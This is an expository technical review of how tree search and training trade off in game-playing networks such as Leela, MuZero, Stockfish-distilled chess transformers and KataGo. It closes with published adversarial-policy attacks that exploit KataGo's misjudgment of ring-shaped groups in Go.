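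In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice. A tree search tries such a move early, so it often only has to swap the network's top two moves. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version on puzzles alone. That version gained the most puzzle accuracy but lost roughly 260 Elo points, so puzzle scores are a poor substitute for results in whole games.

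The strength of Leela's raw network by human standards is still uncertain. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, playing without search, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. But a player rated 2400 has an expected score of 85% against one rated 2100. If there were no draws, that player would win five games in a row almost half the time. For this reason, Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" and describe the network's strength as master level.

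### Mistakes in solved endgames

Ratings compare players with each other, but some chess positions allow a comparison with perfect play. Programmers have solved every endgame with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and stored the results in databases called tablebases. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them in *On the Road to Perfection?* to check Leela's moves in over 20 million four-piece positions. They left out positions in which every move leads to the same result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

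They tested a fully trained network and an early one that had received only 60 updates since starting from random play. The totals below combine their results for six types of four-piece endgame.

| Network | Mistakes by the raw network | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Fully trained | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

In these endgames, the trained network alone made far fewer mistakes than the early network did with a 400-simulation search, so training more than replaced those simulations. Adding the search to the trained network still removed over 98% of its mistakes. In the three-piece endgames, the trained network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions without the search and none with it.

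A small difference in error rate per move can become a large difference in results over a whole game. If a player had to make 30 such decisions and the errors were independent, the raw network, with its error rate of 0.23%, would spoil the result in about 7% of games and the search in about 0.1%. Real errors cluster in difficult positions, so these figures are only an illustration.

Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by what they call decision depth. For a winning position, this is the number of moves to checkmate, counting both sides' moves, if the winner plays the fastest win and the loser resists as long as possible. For a drawn position, it is the length of the longest loss that a wrong move can lead to. The 400-simulation search corrected every mistake at shallow depths. Some mistakes remained at greater depths, but the error rate there did not rise steadily with depth.

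The raw network, by contrast, made more mistakes at depths that few positions share, including shallow ones. In endings with a queen against a rook, for example, only 3.4% of the positions are draws, and the raw network went wrong in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the winning positions. One would expect this from a network that has learned common patterns but seen too few examples of rare ones. The evidence is indirect, however, because Haque and colleagues counted how often each kind of position occurs in the tablebases, not in training.

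Individual positions show that search can correct the policy's choice of move or make it worse. In one, the policy gave a drawing queen move a probability of 10.7% and the winning move 9.7%. But the value network scored the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the other at 0.01, so the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations. In another position, the policy favored the right move, but the value network scored the position after a drawing king move slightly higher, and the search played that move at all three standard simulation limits, the largest of which was 1,600. The search reached positions that the network scored as clearly won only after about 2,200 simulations, and it settled on the right move at 2,700. A search depends on its evaluator, and opponents have exploited this weakness by steering strong Go programs into positions that their networks misjudge.

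### The price of replacing a search with training

Since training and search can partly replace each other, one can ask how much of one it takes to do without the other. Jones provides the only systematic figures, from the 2021 Hex experiments in which ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search. Jones's models normally searched 64 nodes per move. If x is the number of tenfold increases in training needed to reduce this to a single node, then

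15^x = 64, so x = log 64 / log 15 ≈ 1.54

and 10^1.54 is about 34. The raw network would need roughly 34 times as much training to play as well as the original network did with its search. For example, training a program to near-perfect play on a 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. A network that reached the same level without search would need about 100 hours.

The estimate assumes that the exchange rate is constant over the whole range. Jones tested searches of 1 to 512 nodes on the 9×9 board and found a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the 100-hour figure extends that line beyond the training runs. The estimate also assumes that the network stays the same size. If some of the extra training goes into a larger network, each evaluation takes more compute, and the saving per move is less than 64-fold. The data don't show whether the same rate holds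 in chess or Go.

The rate also gives a rough idea of when amortization saves compute overall. Most of the training compute goes to the 64-node searches in the practice games. The longer training uses as much compute as 33 additional runs, and it saves 63 of every 64 evaluations in later play. Leaving aside the compute used to update the network, the searchless player would have to make over 33 times as many moves as the original training run contained before the savings exceeded the extra training compute.

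In Jones's curves, away from the limits of random and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points, so a 34-fold increase would add about 770. The same search must add much less to a network close to perfect play, which has little left to improve. This fits the 123 points that Anthony and colleagues found for fully trained networks on a 9×9 board.

### What search contributes to MuZero

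Board games are unusual in how much damage a single wrong move can do. MuZero, which learns its own world model, also plays the 57 games in a standard Atari benchmark. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the policy played these games well without search, and that adding search helped only slightly, up to about 100 simulations per move. They suggest that the policy had already learned much of what search would otherwise provide. Search helped much more in Go, and it kept helping throughout training.

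A program like MuZero uses search to produce the targets that its policy learns to imitate, to choose the actions that generate its training data, and to choose actions once training is finished. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) separated the effects of these three uses by building versions of MuZero that used search for only some of them. Versions without a full search for the targets looked only one step ahead to compute them, and versions without search for acting sampled their actions from the policy.

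The comparison covered eight tasks. Three were video games: Minipacman, which resembles Pac-Man, and the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero. Three were simulated control problems: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), making a two-legged cheetah run (Cheetah) and making a human figure stand (Humanoid). The other two were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

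| Version | Targets | Actions in training | Actions in evaluation | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One step | Search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Search | Search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Search | Search | Search | 100% |

Search during training accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between the first and last rows. Better targets mattered most in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, while better data mattered most in the other five tasks. In a separate comparison of trained agents, switching search on at evaluation added a median of 7.4 percentage points, and only Acrobot and 9×9 Go benefited strongly.

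On most of these tasks, a distilled policy gets most of the benefit of search, and the search that trains it may not need to look far ahead. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps, the resulting policies were still reasonably good, even in Sokoban and Go.

This doesn't show that the policies had become good at difficult planning. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments require little of it. The Sokoban results may also understate the value of search, because the full MuZero already solved 97% of the levels, which leaves little room for search to show an advantage at evaluation. The searches were also small, with 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

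### The limits of a learned model

More search can make MuZero worse. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal search. This may be because small errors in MuZero's learned model build up along a line of play.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured these errors on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. They chose sequences of h actions and compared the rewards that the model predicted with the rewards that the real environment gave. The error for one sequence is

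| Σ γ^k · r(k) − Σ γ^k · u(k) |

where both sums run over the steps k from 0 to h − 1, r(k) is the real reward at step k, u(k) is the predicted reward, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Predictions over a few steps were very accurate, but the error grew with the length of the sequence. It was also larger for sequences that MuZero itself was unlikely to choose.

The second result shows a limit on what the search can discover. To improve on the policy, the search has to find good actions that the policy neglects, but the model has the least training data for those actions. He and colleagues tested this by removing the policy's guidance, so the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. In Cart Pole, the search still worked to some extent, though far less well than with the true environment.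 In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

When the policy guided the search again, the search stayed closer to familiar actions and its predictions were more accurate. The search then improved somewhat on the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but could not beat it in Breakout. The complete MuZero agents, which also used their value networks, clearly outscored their raw policies in all three tasks. Some of the benefit of MuZero's search may therefore come from the value network rather than the model. The raw policies in that comparison sampled actions in proportion to their probabilities, which may also have lowered their scores.

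Errors in the learned model are only part of the explanation, however. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero searched as well with its learned model as with the true rules, even at ten seconds per move after training with searches of a tenth of a second. When Hamrick and colleagues gave their agents the real simulator instead of the learned model, larger searches raised the median score by only about 2 points.

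The value network can also be unreliable. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy's preferences. Performance collapsed even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying each action once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy. The value network had learned from situations reached through good play, so it was unreliable about the results of actions that a good player would avoid. In chess, however, choosing the legal move with the highest value beat following the policy for both AlphaZero and Leela.

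Hamrick and colleagues tested how much search helps in unfamiliar surroundings, where one might expect it to help most because it can work out answers that training never supplied. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then placed them in mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But even then, scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes, because the policy and value network guiding the search had not adapted to them.

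## Chess transformers that play without search

AlphaZero's and Leela's networks were trained to work inside a search program, so their strength without search is largely a by-product. Ruoss and colleagues instead trained transformers to play without a tree search, using evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish 16 as training data. Stockfish searches deeply and uses a small, fast network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The best of the transformers plays better than nearly all the humans it meets online, but it scores far below Stockfish.

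### Fifteen billion judgements from Stockfish

The ChessBench dataset began with 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled position-move pairs. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to do this.

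Stockfish expresses an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. If c is that number, the conversion to a winning chance in per cent is

100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · c))

An advantage of one pawn converts to a 59% chance of winning, three pawns to 75% and ten pawns to 97.5%. Ruoss and colleagues counted every forced checkmate as 100%. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move, averages the predicted bins into an expected chance of winning, and picks the move with the highest chance.

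As with visit shares in Hex, each label gives the result of a search but not the continuations behind it.

The table shows results for three sizes of network and for the teacher. The tournament ratings are anchored to the largest network's Lichess rating against other bots, so that network's two ratings are the same.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
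| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 on Lichess when it played only humans. The tournament better measures how well it copied its teacher, Stockfish. The network rated 412 points lower there, which means an expected score of about 9% against the teacher. The teacher was itself weaker than Stockfish at its best, because it had to spend equal time on good and hopeless moves. Stockfish reached 2935 when it could divide the same total time, about 1.5 seconds, freely among moves.

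A larger network may not close the gap. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, and doubling the size from there added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, closing the gap would take about ten more doublings, or roughly 300 billion parameters. Even the last 40-point gain is doubtful, because *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a chess transformer that follows written instructions about style, found the largest of the same three networks weaker than the middle one. Based on their results against Stockfish, it rates the three, from smallest to largest, at 2403, 2584 and 2505.

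Better labels did not help, at least for a small network. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to judge each move, a 9-million-parameter network trained on the results solved 83.3% of the puzzles instead of 84.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The limit seems to be how much of the search a network of that size can learn.

Playing without a tree search saved time. The largest network averaged 57 milliseconds per move, compared with 1.5 seconds for the teacher. But Leela with a 400-simulation search took only 116 milliseconds and was rated 559 points higher than the network.

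### Memorization and depth

The network cannot have played this well by looking up stored positions. In a test set of ordinary games, 14.7% of positions also occur in the training data, but most of these come from the first few moves. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the 10,000 puzzles occur there. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, so it must have solved at least 9,400 whose starting positions were not in the training data.

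The largest network also had too little room to store all the labels. Recording which of 128 bins a label falls in takes 7 bits, so 15.3 billion labels take about 107 billion bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the network holds under 9 billion. Similar positions have similar labels, so a network could compress them to some extent, but finding what similar positions have in common is already a form of generalization.

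This rules out memorized positions but not memorized patterns. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start, and it was rated 1539 against bots, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. The two ratings come from different sets of games, so the size of the drop is approximate. Such a large drop is consistent with pattern matching, though it doesn't rule out search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports more favourable results for a similar network trained on Stockfish 17. As its title indicates, it finds signs that such networks can combine familiar elements on unfamiliar boards.

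Varying the number of layers is a rough test of whether a network looks ahead internally. A transformer that works through a line of play one step at a time needs layers for each step, so a deeper network could look further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small network while keeping its parameter count constant.

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
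| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

The paper concludes that adding layers helps up to about 16 and then stops helping. With 1,000 puzzles, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the last three results are statistically indistinguishable and the plateau may begin at 8 layers. The results show no sign of a computation that reaches further ahead as layers are added. This is only weak evidence against such a computation, because the deeper networks had to be narrower and may have lacked the capacity to use their extra layers.

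### One pass, or one pass for every move

The player that Ruoss and colleagues call searchless still has a selection loop. As with the value networks of AlphaZero and Leela, ordinary code outside the network compares the scores of all legal moves, which amounts to a search one step deep. The only difference is that the code doesn't compute the position each move leads to, so the network has to account for the move's effect itself. The loop never tries the opponent's replies, so any information about them has to be in the single number the network gives each move.

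A pure policy doesn't need this loop, because one pass gives a probability for every move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained one to predict only the move Stockfish chose. With 9 million parameters and the same number of training examples, it was 252 points weaker than the network that scored each move. They suspect that much of the difference comes from the training data rather than the loop, because the best move alone, like the chosen-move targets in Hex, doesn't show how good the other moves were. They expect that training on Stockfish's scores for all the moves would largely close the gap, but they didn't test this.

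Monroe and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2026 with Chessformer, the design behind Leela's recent transformers. Their network learned from games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. It has both a policy output and a value output, so the same network can choose moves using either one. The table also includes the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, which played in the same tournament. The ratings have margins of error of about 36 points.

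| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Arithmetic operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, one pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, every legal move scored | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, every legal move scored | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

Scoring every move gained 92 points, an expected score of about 63% against the one-pass player, and eliminated more than half of the puzzle failures. It required twenty times as much computation. The gain is much smaller than the 252 points in the earlier experiment, which supports the suspicion that the training data caused most of that difference.

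Chessformer's single pass was also stronger than the older network's full comparison of moves, with less than a fiftieth of the computation. Part of the reason is its design. Ruoss and colleagues fed the board to the transformer as a line of symbols, and the network's built-in measure of distance followed that line. Opposite corners of the board were therefore as far apart as possible, although a bishop can move between them in one turn. Chessformer treats each square as a separate unit and adjusts the connections between squares to the position. In a controlled test on small networks, this adjustment added 83 points over the simplest alternative. The two networks also had different teachers, which may account for some of the difference.

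Soon after the DeepMind results appeared, Leela's developers (Lc0, 2024) reported that their newest transformer, using one pass for each move it played, solved more of 1,000 difficult puzzles than DeepMind's largest network did by scoring every legal move. They put the usual benefit of scoring every move at about 150 points on such puzzles.

### Won positions, repetitions and tactics

Some of the failures of Ruoss and colleagues' player come from the way they set up its training. In a completely won position, it often plays aimlessly. Every forced mate has the same label of 100%, and any advantage of more than about 13 pawns falls in the same top bin, so the labels don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one. In one game, it chose a mate in five over a mate in three. It also has no record of its previous moves, so it may switch from one winning plan to another between turns. Prolonging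 the game gives it more chances to make a mistake and fail to win.

To fix this, if the five best moves all score above 99%, the program checks them with Stockfish and plays the one that Stockfish ranks highest. The published player therefore relies on search to finish some of its games.

The network also cannot detect a draw by repetition, which occurs when the same position arises three times, because it receives only the current position. The program works around this by setting a move's winning chance to 50% if the move would bring about the third occurrence, but it still cannot anticipate a forced repetition. This weakness has little to do with amortization, since a network can receive earlier positions as input. Chessformer's input includes the previous seven.

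Strong human players reviewed the network's games for Ruoss and colleagues and found that most of its losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network's bishop captured a pawn at the edge of the board. White then advanced the neighbouring pawn, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to take it. A search of a few moves would have found this reply. In another game, the network's evaluation favoured its own side after a rook sacrifice, while Stockfish's favoured the opponent. One move later, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's, so looking slightly further ahead with the same network might have corrected the error.

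Miłosz and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the length of a forced mate, using the Leela transformer BT4 with one pass per move. A mate in three requires three correct moves in a row from the winning side, so longer mates would be harder to solve even if every move were equally easy to find. The last column corrects for this by estimating how often the network found the first move, dividing its success rate by its rate on mates one move shorter. The estimate assumes that the rest of the solution is about as hard as an ordinary puzzle of that length.

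| Length of mate | Whole solution correct | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

Even with the correction, accuracy falls steadily as the mate gets further away, rather than dropping suddenly as it might if the network searched exhaustively to a fixed depth. The decline is consistent with pattern matching, because longer combinations vary more and resemble the training data less. It is also consistent with look-ahead that sometimes goes wrong, because longer lines give more chances for error.

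### The dispute over the word "grandmaster"

Ruoss and colleagues describe the rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. Arjun Panickssery questioned this in the LessWrong post *Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster-level chess*. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from the international chess federation FIDE. Panickssery guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for players of the same skill, and perhaps more at the top, where Lichess mostly pairs strong players with weaker ones. By that estimate, 2900 on Lichess might barely meet the grandmaster standard, and the rating of 2299 against bots might correspond to a FIDE rating of about 2000. Opponents also had to seek out and challenge the bot, so they may not have been typical players.

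The research team replied in the comments that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans of all levels. Panickssery accepted this and updated the post. A player would win six straight games against an equal opponent less than 2% of the time, even if draws were impossible. But the result was unpublished, and the team had also played other grandmasters, so this match may have been one of the better ones.

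Another commenter raised a problem that the 6–0 result doesn't resolve. Human players get stronger with more time to think, but a network that always does the same computation does not, so blitz suits the network best. Miłosz and colleagues make a similar point about all such networks, none of which has played at the slow time controls of classical tournaments. Stockfish's help in won positions may also have raised the rating somewhat.

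The gap of almost 600 points between the two Lichess ratings has several possible causes. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans tend to resign lost positions, so the network does not have to finish winning those games, whereas bots play on. Bots may also punish tactical errors that humans miss, and the two groups play each other so rarely that their ratings may not be on the same scale. "Grandmaster level in online blitz" fairly describes the results against humans, but the wider claim to grandmaster level remains untested.

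### Training a network for play without search

Chessformer and the networks of Ruoss and colleagues all learned by imitation. Miłosz and colleagues consider this the wrong goal for a network that will play without search. In a short self-play experiment, they instead trained BT4 on the results of its own searchless play, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%.

The method judges each move by how much it improves on expectations. If v(s) is the network's estimate of the expected score for the player to move, between 0 and 1, and s′ is the position after the move, then the improvement is

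A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

The first term is 1 − v(s′) because the opponent is the player to move in s′. Suppose the network estimates its score at 0.5, plays a sacrifice, and then estimates the opponent's score at 0.1. Then A is 0.4, and training makes the sacrifice more likely in similar positions. The policy thus learns some of what the value output would contribute if the program used it to score every move.

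A network can sometimes recognize a winning move that its policy doesn't choose. Miłosz and colleagues show six puzzles that BT4 failed and a retrained version solved. In five of them, the original network's value output rated the winning move above the policy's choice. In one, it gave a queen sacrifice a score of 100% and no other move more than 62%, yet the policy ranked the sacrifice third. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a similar effect inside a related network, where later layers can override a winning move found by earlier layers. The six puzzles are selected examples, so they don't show how common such disagreements are.

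The penalty that holds the policy to the original network's promising moves is

β · Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / π(a))

where p is the original policy, π is the new one, and the sum runs over all legal moves. With natural logarithms, cutting a move from 30% to 10% adds 0.33 to the sum, and cutting it to 0.1% adds 1.71. The best results on puzzles came with β = 0.01. Without any penalty, the network collapsed onto a single line in the opening, which took up 99.9% of its probability.

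The gains in playing strength were slight. The highest-rated version was 17 ± 8 Elo points above the original. It won 361 games against the original, drew 318 and lost 321. These results probably overstate the improvement, because this version was the best of many. The version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of the test puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points, winning 169 games against the original and losing 730. It trained on positions from a puzzle collection rather than from its own games, which is the mismatch DAgger was designed to avoid.

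Learning from self-play helped much more in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In *Mastering Chinese Chess AI(Xiangqi) Without Search*, Lin, Shu and Chen (2024) first trained a network to imitate strong human players and a conventional search program. It won 65.1% of its games against a search program that ranked among the top 10% of human players. After further training against a pool of its own earlier versions, it won 92.5%, and its rank among human players rose from the top 3% to the top 0.1%. The players and program it had imitated were much weaker than Leela's search, so it had more left to learn after imitation. Its input also listed both players' possible moves, so ordinary code did a small part of the lookahead.

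The size of the gains in the chess experiment depended on how much probability the original network, BT4, had given to the correct move. In the 100,000-puzzle test, BT4 chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions. Miłosz and colleagues sorted these positions by that probability and counted how many the two versions with a penalty of this general kind got right.

| Original probability of the correct move | Positions | Corrected after training |
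|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | None |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

Self-play can reinforce a move only after the network has tried it, and these networks rarely try moves they give a low probability. The retraining therefore mostly promoted moves that already ranked near the top. It corrected none of the 390 positions where the right move had a probability below 5%, so the true correction rate for such positions is probably under 1%, although the run lasted only 2,000 steps and a longer one might do better. A tree search depends less on the network's initial probabilities, because its bonus for rarely tried moves eventually makes it try even a move that the policy rates at 2%.

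## Go programs beaten in positions their networks misjudge

Even a search that tries every move can reject the right one if its value network misjudges the positions that follow. In Go, for example, a program that plays like a beginner won most of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

### Groups, liberties and rings

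In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe for good, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

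KataGo's weakness involves large groups that form a ring, usually around a few enemy stones. Such a ring can be captured like any other group if it lacks two eyes and the opponent surrounds it, but KataGo's network tends to rate it as safe until just before the capture.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found this weakness by training a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They used AlphaZero's method, except that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its searches, the adversary used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies, which helped it find lines where the network goes wrong.

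The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's raw network by getting it to pass while behind on points, then passing as well. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with just eight visits (simulations) per move, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits. Search could correct the network's mistake because the loss was one move away and the rules give the exact result of a finished game.

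Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which learned the attack on rings. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing restriction.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
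| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures have margins of error of 11 to 12 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary generally plays poorly. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level, on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it. Yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so a rating based only on those games would put it far above every human. Elo ratings predict results well only if a player who beats strong opponents also tends to beat weak ones.

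In a typical loss, KataGo builds a large lead and estimates its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often only one move before the opponent captures a ring of KataGo's stones. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo could still have saved the ring as late as move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

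People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He places some stones for KataGo to surround, encircles the resulting ring, and completes the capture before KataGo defends. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server, and he also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He beat Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, when it used 100,000 visits per move. The weakness therefore extends beyond KataGo and beyond one memorized sequence of moves.

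### Counting liberties around a ring

To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing one or two stones, keeping the best move and the safety of every group the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. They then compared the network's internal activity in the two positions. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one number for each point on the board) differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original network and a version retrained on such rings. A similar change near an already broken ring produced nothing unusual in these channels. The channels therefore seem to respond to the ring itself, although the error may begin in earlier layers.

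KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, a count of liberties has to pass from stone to stone. Each stone can add its own liberties to the number arriving from one side and pass the total to the other. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the count returns to stones it has already passed, and their liberties are added again. If a ring of 16 stones has three liberties and the count moves one stone per layer, the total is three after 16 layers and six after 32.

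A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which uses more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to favor the harder method. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation. In a later comment on Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), he suggested that the network may overcount eyes in the same way. That would be a worse error, because groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe in the training games.

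Convolution can't be the whole explanation, however. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program that uses a transformer instead. At 65,536 visits per move, it played about as well as top professionals but lost 78% of its games to an adversary that attacked its rings.

Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots. If neither side detects that a ring is vulnerable, the ring may survive to the end of the game, and the result trains the value network to treat it as safe. The policy can then learn the same error from the search.

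### Why more search helps so slowly

Averaging evaluations doesn't cancel the network's errors in these games, because nearly every position in the search tree contains the same ring and the network overrates almost all of those positions.

Suppose KataGo is considering a careless move that leaves its ring open to capture. The network scores a position at 0.99 while the ring is on the board and at 0.01 after the capture. If a fraction f of the simulations reach the capture, the careless move's average score is

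(1 − f) · 0.99 + f · 0.01

Suppose also that the move that saves the ring scores 0.95, because it gives up points elsewhere. The search will then rank the careless move higher until f exceeds about 4%. At first f is close to zero, because the scores don't reflect the danger of the opponent's surrounding moves. Once some simulations reach the capture, the search sends more of them down that line and the average falls quickly. This may be why KataGo's estimates collapse so suddenly.

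Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needed to find a winning move in ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each game, they found the last position from which it could still have won. With 5,000 visits it chose a winning move in two of the ten positions, with 50,000 in five and with 500,000 in eight. Search can therefore correct many of these errors, but only with far more visits than KataGo used in the games.

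These losses were to an early version of the adversary. The final version had trained against searches of up to 131,072 visits, and it set traps that took more moves to play out. In a sample of 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid defeat, compared with 6.4 moves in games against smaller searches. If each player has ten plausible moves per turn, looking two moves further means considering a hundred times as many lines. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

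### Reading a ladder in one pass

Ladders, which AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn, are much longer sequences than these captures, but a raw network can judge at least simple ones. The attacker threatens to capture on every move, and the defender adds a stone to escape each time, so neither side has much choice. If the ladder reaches the edge of the board, the attacker captures all the fleeing stones. If it runs into one of the defender's other stones, called a ladder breaker, the defender escapes.

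KataGo receives information about ladders from hand-written code. Leela Zero doesn't, so its raw network has to judge them in a single pass. Du tested it on 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. The policy gave the attacker's next ladder move an average probability, calculated on a logarithmic scale, of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

Du then used activation patching to find where the network stores this judgement, copying internal activity from the board with a breaker into the network's pass on the board without one. The effect of a patch is

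(L(patched) − L(no breaker)) / (L(breaker) − L(no breaker))

where L is the average logarithm of the ladder move's probability. Patching a single channel in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a drop in probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%.

The signal appears almost as early as information from the breaker can reach that part of the network. This suggests the network checks for a stone in the ladder's path instead of working through the moves one by one, although the experiment can't rule out a compressed form of look-ahead. Neither method would require the network to compare alternatives, so the timing isn't evidence of an internal search.

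The length of a sequence therefore doesn't determine whether a network can learn its result. Ladders are a basic tactic and follow a regular pattern, while large vulnerable rings are rare. However, the boards in Du's test were simple, and Wang and colleagues note that Go programs without special code still misread some ladders, even with thousands of visits per move.

### Retraining and new attacks

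In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with vulnerable rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of its games against the raw network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on two later versions of KataGo. They also tried a more intensive defence on an older version, alternating nine times between retraining KataGo and retraining the adversary. The table shows how often the last adversary trained against each network won.

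| Network under attack | KataGo uses 4,096 visits | KataGo uses 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 59% | 42% |

Between the first two tests, Wu added positions from the first attack to KataGo's training, and that attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But a new adversary, which used larger and longer rings, did better against the May 2024 network than the old adversary had done against that network's predecessor. Training the new adversary, including the earlier versions it built on, took only 9% as much computation as training KataGo. To a human player, the variants are almost the same and call for the same simple defence of capturing the stones inside the ring first. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

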